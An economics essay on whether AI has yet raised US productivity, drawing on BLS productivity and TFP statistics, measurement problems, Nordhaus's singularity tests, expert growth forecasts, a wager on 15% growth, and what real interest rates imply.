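Expanding the supply of electricity, chip factories and buildings takes time. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency projects that their consumption will double by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the share of human work done with AI rises more than twentyfold between mid-2026 and 2030. If data centres' power supply only doubled, most of that increase would have to come from more efficient chips and software, or from shifting data centres away from other uses. AI can speed up software improvements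 almost immediately. It can also help design better chips and power stations, but companies then have to build them, and AI would need capable robots to make construction much faster.

Better AI may not reduce demand for services that people want from other people, such as nursing or live music, and might even increase it by making people richer. A shortage of buyers is a different problem, which governments could reduce with transfers or central banks with lower interest rates. Firms might still delay investment until they saw enough customers, even if the technology was ready.

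## What productivity statistics show so far

American output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. AI probably explains only a small part of the improvement, and TFP, which should eventually show AI's larger effects, has risen much less. The official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which reports labour productivity every quarter and TFP once a year.

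### The latest figures

BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. It grew 2.4% over the latest four quarters and has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Recent growth is close to the postwar average, and looks fast mainly because growth in the 2010s was slow.

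Productivity growth figures for a single quarter are unreliable. In November, BLS had put third-quarter growth at 3.6%. It first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, cut that to 0.3%, and then, according to the Department of Labor (2026), raised it back to 0.8%. BLS finds that the third estimate for a quarter falls between 1.1 points below the first and 1.4 points above it about four-fifths of the time. Most estimates of AI's yearly contribution to productivity growth are smaller than those margins.

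Annual figures are steadier. After an autumn revision of the national accounts, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for November gave labour productivity growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. The latest annual TFP figures are older. They come from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published on 19 March, and cover private business outside farming:

| Period | Labour productivity growth, a year | TFP growth, a year |
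|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

The autumn revision added 0.2 percentage points to output growth in 2025 and left hours unchanged, so TFP growth for that year will probably rise to about 1.0%, unless BLS also changes its estimate of capital. A year earlier, BLS raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3% to 1.5% in the same way.

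TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of a BLS release from November.

### Why labour productivity and TFP can diverge

Growth accounting divides labour productivity growth between capital per hour, the quality of labour and TFP. In 2025, capital per hour grew 2.3% and contributed 0.9 points, which implies an α of about 0.39. Changes in the age and education of the workforce contributed 0.4 points, and TFP the other 0.8. (The parts add up to 2.1 instead of 2.2 because of rounding.)

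Suppose companies had also built enough data centres to make capital grow one percentage point faster, with the same hours of work. If the data centres produce as much as other capital that cost the same, output grows 0.39 points faster. If they don't yet have power or customers, output grows no faster.

| Growth in the year | BLS figures for 2025 | Extra data centres in full use | Extra data centres standing idle |
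|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Output | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Labour productivity | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A data-centre boom can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, and can even lower TFP for a while. TFP rises later if the software the data centres run improves or firms find more valuable uses for it.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that labour productivity has grown faster than TFP in recent years, while companies have invested heavily in AI. Its statistical model sorts the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability that the economy was in a fast-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

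The BLS figures for 2025 fit this explanation less well. Capital grew 2.7%, as it had in 2024, and the contribution of capital per hour fell from 1.1 points to 0.9. However, BLS first estimates capital for the latest year from six broad types of asset, instead of the usual 90. AI chips lose value quickly, so a dollar of chips has to provide more services each year than a dollar of trucks. An estimate that groups both under "equipment" misses any shift towards chips. If there was such a shift in 2025, capital grew faster than 2.7% and TFP grew more slowly than 0.8%.

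### How much of the pickup comes from AI

Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, reports that output per hour in business has risen 2.5% a year since early 2023, one percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022. TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7% a year, which accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Investment and heavier use of existing workers and machines account for most of the rest. TFP grew faster, at 2% a year, during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

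The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper finished mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup largely to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Yet the economists think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, because AI is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to other inventions.

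The industries that use AI most don't yet show a consistent pattern. Li compares each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution before the pandemic. Among the four heaviest users of AI, professional services contributed more than before, but information, finance and education did not.

A later figure for the information industry is much stronger. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in this industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The industry had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest growth was about six points above that average. It employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the industry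 makes up roughly 7% of the economy. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

Not all of that is necessarily due to AI helping people work better. The industry includes data centres, which need few staff, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody's job changes. The figure also measures output per worker rather than per hour, and covers only one year.

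In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to national productivity since 2019. That is less than 0.1 points a year, or about 0.14 if it all came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

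Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP growth in 2026 had been negative. His first claim is hard to reconcile with the BLS figures, in which TFP accounted for half of labour productivity growth in 2024. His claim about 2026 had better support at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, updated in August, showed TFP growing at an annual rate of 0.2% in the first quarter and shrinking at 0.3% in the second, so the average was just below zero.

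The autumn revision raised estimated second-quarter productivity growth in business by 0.8 points, enough to make that average slightly positive if the other inputs stay the same. After the strong third quarter, TFP is unlikely to fall for 2026 as a whole.

The San Francisco Fed also adjusts TFP for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The adjusted series fell at an annual rate of about 2.2% in the first half of 2026, because the bank estimated that firms were using both much more intensively. American technology did not deteriorate at that rate, so the fall is better evidence of measurement problems than of AI failing. The bank lists corrections that the quarterly series leaves out.

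### What the statistics may miss

Productivity statistics may be misleading because companies spend a lot of time preparing to use AI by retraining staff, organising data and redesigning work. National accounts mostly don't count the results as output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show that this makes TFP growth look too low when a major technology first spreads and too high later.

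For example, suppose a firm produces $100 million of output a year. For three years, it moves staff who would have produced $2 million of that output to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output drops to $98 million with the same workers and machines, so TFP appears to fall 2% in the first year. It then stays flat while the project continues at the same size. In the fourth year, the staff return to their old work and the redesign adds $1 million of output. Measured output rises to $101 million, and TFP appears to rise 3%. Part of that rise is a return on the earlier investment, which the statistics never recorded.

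Furman described firms at each stage of this process. Some have hired people to experiment with AI and are less productive as a result, most have not adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have found large gains.

The effect can be large over a long period. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment behind computers and software would put American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level. But unmeasured investment is difficult to reconcile with a large understatement of growth every year. To lower measured growth by one point a year, it would have to increase by at least 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion, every year. After three years, over $900 billion a year of additional work would go uncounted.

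Free services also bias measured TFP downwards. If someone asks a free chatbot for help with a tax return, GDP includes little or none of the benefit, and may even fall if that person used to pay an accountant. When an employee uses the same chatbot at work, however, GDP does include any extra output the firm sells, so the gains it misses from free AI are mainly those from personal use.

Statisticians can also miss improvements in paid services. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $20 to $25 because it now includes an assistant worth $5. Statisticians should record this as 25% more output at the same price. If they miss the improvement, they record 25% inflation and no growth, and measured TFP is too low.

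This error matters most for software that consumers buy or firms export. When another domestic firm buys the software as an input, the software company looks less productive than it is, the customer looks more productive than it is, and the two errors roughly cancel in the national total.

Statisticians can overstate TFP growth when they undercount improvements in machinery. If they understate how much better each new generation of imported chips is, they undercount growth in American capital, and some of the extra output from those chips appears as TFP. For chips made in the United States, they would also undercount the output of the factories that make them, which offsets part of the error.

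An undercount of workers would also make measured TFP too high. Early in 2026, BLS lowered its figures for hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025 but did not change those for output, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* commentary warns that the underlying data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If 1% of hours went uncounted in a year, measured labour productivity growth would be one percentage point too high and TFP growth about 0.6 points too high.

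So not all of these errors hide gains from AI, and nobody has a reliable estimate of their combined size. Firms' unmeasured reorganisation is the best reason to think TFP currently understates progress, because so many firms are only starting to use AI.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, a point after which advances in computing would make growth accelerate sharply. This could happen if consumers moved their spending towards fast-improving information goods, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease, or if computers and software became good enough substitutes for labour. Nordhaus worked out which trends should appear in the data before a singularity.

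The main tests are below, with current American figures where they exist:

| What should be happening | Nordhaus's finding | Current data |
|---|---|---|
| Information goods take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper | No | No direct figure; computing's share of business income has fallen since about 2000 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No; TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, against 1.3% a year in 2000–07 |
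| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Yes; labour's share fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Slightly, since 2025 |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Yes | Probably; software, research and other intellectual property supplied 1.6 of the 2.7 points of capital growth in 2024 |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | No; real hourly pay rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

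Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the two trends that pointed towards one would take about a century to reach it.

Capital may have begun to grow faster than output. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on capital productivity shows output growing faster than capital by 0.7 percentage points in 2023 and 0.3 points in 2024, then more slowly by 0.1 points in 2025. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly data, capital outgrew output by about 0.6 points in the year to mid-2026, though the later revision to output would reduce that gap. Capital would outgrow output in this way if economic growth were about to accelerate, but also if too many data centres had been built.

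The record low labour share is more striking, but it was falling long before generative AI. In the third quarter, hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.8% while output per hour grew at 4.9%, so part of the latest drop may reverse when growth returns to normal.

The wage test is less useful than the others. In Nordhaus's model, abundant capital makes workers more valuable, but in the robot model described earlier, wages can fall as growth rises. Slow wage growth therefore doesn't rule out an approaching acceleration in economic growth.

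All these tests also assume that a singularity would build up gradually, so they would give little warning of a sudden switch like the one in the robot model.

### Why weak effects today fit very different futures

AI currently does too little of the economy's work to have a large effect on productivity. The three scenarios in the Anthropic Institute model all start with AI involved in about 1.4% of human work in mid-2026. If AI makes that work 35% more productive, and labour receives 60% of income, TFP is about 0.25% higher in total. That is roughly consistent with Furman's estimate, since labour productivity rises by more than TFP. From that starting point, growth barely speeds up by 2030 in one scenario and reaches double digits in another.

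Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If that contribution stays the same, it will always be hard to see in the statistics. If it doubles every year, it will reach 0.4 points after two years, which is still well within the usual revisions to a quarterly figure, and 3.2 points after five years.

Productivity growth can start slowly and then speed up. Fortune (2026) reports that heavy spending on information technology between the 1970s and 1990s did not improve measured efficiency for a long time. The San Francisco Fed reran its model using only data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The estimated probability of fast growth was rising but was still too low to identify the boom with confidence. Labour productivity gave a more optimistic signal than TFP, as it does now.

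The comparison is little help in judging how likely another boom is, because high investment and weak TFP growth would also be the first signs of an investment boom that disappoints. Even if AI repeats the 1990s boom, labour productivity growth would reach only about 3.3% a year, as it did from 1996 to 2004, which is far below explosive growth.

Current data are evidence against AI having already caused a large acceleration in output, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. If TFP grew by more than 2% a year for several years, across many industries and even after investment slowed, it would be hard to explain that growth as a temporary boom.

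## What forecasters, bettors and markets expect

Any forecast of growth in the 2030s therefore depends on judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public.

Everyone estimated the probability of three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

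- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

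An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents then forecast growth, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. The table shows median forecasts in percent a year, averaged over the five years before each date, with the two AI groups combined:

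| Group | GDP to 2030 | GDP to 2030, rapid | GDP to 2050 | GDP to 2050, rapid | TFP to 2050 | TFP to 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

All groups expect growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030. That is slightly optimistic, since eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with were between 1.9% and 2.1%. But even assuming rapid AI progress, every group's median forecast is far below the 30% a year that some growth theorists discuss.

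The economists' forecast for rapid progress still implies a large effect, spread over decades. If TFP growth rises evenly from the 2.0% they forecast for the late 2020s to 2.5% for the late 2040s, TFP in 2050 will be about 36% higher than if it had kept growing at its recent 1% a year. The gain in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is only 13%, but it comes by 2030.

The most common reason economists gave was slow adoption, like that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Slow adoption explains the 2030 figure better than the 2050 one, because by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to adopt these machines.

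The survey has weaknesses. Few of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted took part, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of especially well-known ones. The survey also prominently showed respondents past growth rates, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the historical average.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates, such as 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who agreed on what AI will be able to do would mostly agree on growth.

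Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They split the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
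| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about how much the economy would grow for a given level of AI.

However, the 0.3% is so low partly because these economists expect even rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more, but that gap of 13 points changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same gap would change expected growth by almost four points. Disagreement about AI could therefore matter much more among the people Cunningham compared, whose growth forecasts vary more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement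 on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives published estimates ranging from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. By a rough estimate, correcting this would move only one or two percentage points of the total.

The forecasts for rapid progress are better evidence against Cunningham's view than the 0.3%. Economists who assumed that machines would surpass people at most tasks still expected growth of 3.3% to 3.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, think growth above 30% this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. This disagreement is largely, but not entirely, about economics. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which would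 leave more physical bottlenecks.

### The record so far

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
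| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts made one year ahead were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was a cybersecurity benchmark, where AI beat the forecast by 20 points.

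Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters can be far off about AI and still be close on GDP. AI revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. A better mathematics score doesn't raise output until someone uses that ability to produce something, and even then weak links can limit the gain.

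The economists' own answers imply the same thing. If they became certain of rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast to 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Another group of experts, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely, but Karger and colleagues found that the group's economic forecasts were almost the same as the economists'.

This record can't show whether 3.3% is a good forecast for a world with highly capable AI, because nobody can yet test a forecast about machines that outperform people at most tasks. If those machines arrive years earlier than forecasters expected, any large effect on growth could also come earlier.

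### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes a wager, for money, on such an effect. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that real GDP per person in the United States would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000, and Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. The 15% is measured from the highest level that GDP per person had reached at least a year earlier, so that recovery from a recession doesn't count towards it. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

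At odds of 4:1, the side betting on fast growth gains $4 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of fast growth, that side breaks even when

4p = 1 − p, so p = 20%

Someone who cares only about expected winnings would bet on fast growth if they think its probability is above 20%, and against it if they think it is below. The odds don't show how far anyone's belief is from 20%, so Moll might think the probability is 1% or 15%. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on Marginal Revolution, calls the bet a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

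Money may also be worth less to people after an economic boom. If an extra dollar were worth half as much to them after a boom, the break-even condition would be 2p = 1 − p, so p would be a third. Moll could then sensibly take the bet even if he thought fast growth had a 30% chance. The adjustment is less clear for MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need money more in a boom driven by AI. The bettors also put no money aside in advance, so each has to trust the other to pay.

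With a 15% threshold, Moll would win even if GDP per person grew 12% a year for five years, which would make Americans 76% richer. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4% in 2030, so growth per person would be very close to the threshold after subtracting population growth. A win for Moll would therefore be weak evidence against growth of 5% or even 10%.

Probabilities for advanced AI are easy to confuse with probabilities for economic growth. Patel (2026) hosted a November discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software explosion on a roughly fixed supply of chips over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

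Erdil's 10–20% isn't directly comparable to the bet's 20%, because it measures the chance of a software explosion in AI, not of faster economic growth. If half of such explosions led to 15% economic growth by 2033, they would add only 5–10 percentage points to the probability that MacAskill's side wins.

### What interest rates show

Many more people risk money on the future by buying long-term bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer savers a higher return. Expecting AI to cause human extinction would also raise rates, because people would again have little reason to save.

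In a simple version of the standard theory,

real interest rate = impatience + c × growth of consumption per person + yearly risk of extinction

where c measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If c is 1, impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 15% a year after five years. The real rate on a ten-year bond would then rise from 3.0% to 4.0%. If they were certain of the jump, the rate would be 9.4%. So if investors take even a modest probability of explosive growth within the decade seriously, bond prices should reflect it.

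Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and the data points overlap. They found a similar link using surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. None of these data include growth anywhere near 15%, so estimates of the effect in such a boom rely on theory.

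Share prices are harder to interpret. When the Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over ten years, Pete Klenow of Stanford answered, "The stock market seems to think so." But Chow and colleagues point out that while faster growth raises future profits, the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices.

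American real rates are currently high. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and slightly higher four days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). It had been 2.44% at a government auction in July. Much of the increase came within ten days in November, when the yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

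If expectations of explosive growth caused the whole rise since July, the example above implies that investors now think such growth is about ten percentage points more likely. That is probably too high, because there are other explanations. 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), an AI-generated market report, cites rapid borrowing by governments and companies, large budget deficits and worries about inflation. The Federal Reserve also raised its interest rate in September, for the first time since 2023.

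Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real yields, so higher expected inflation can't be the main cause. Borrowing and the Federal Reserve remain possible explanations. AI may have contributed through borrowing, because companies need money to build data centres now, whether or not they later speed up economic growth.

The simple formula also gives a real rate near 3% for ordinary growth of 2%. An auction of these bonds last produced a yield above September's 2.65% in October 2008. The yield then was 2.85%, during a financial crisis, when few investors were expecting a boom.
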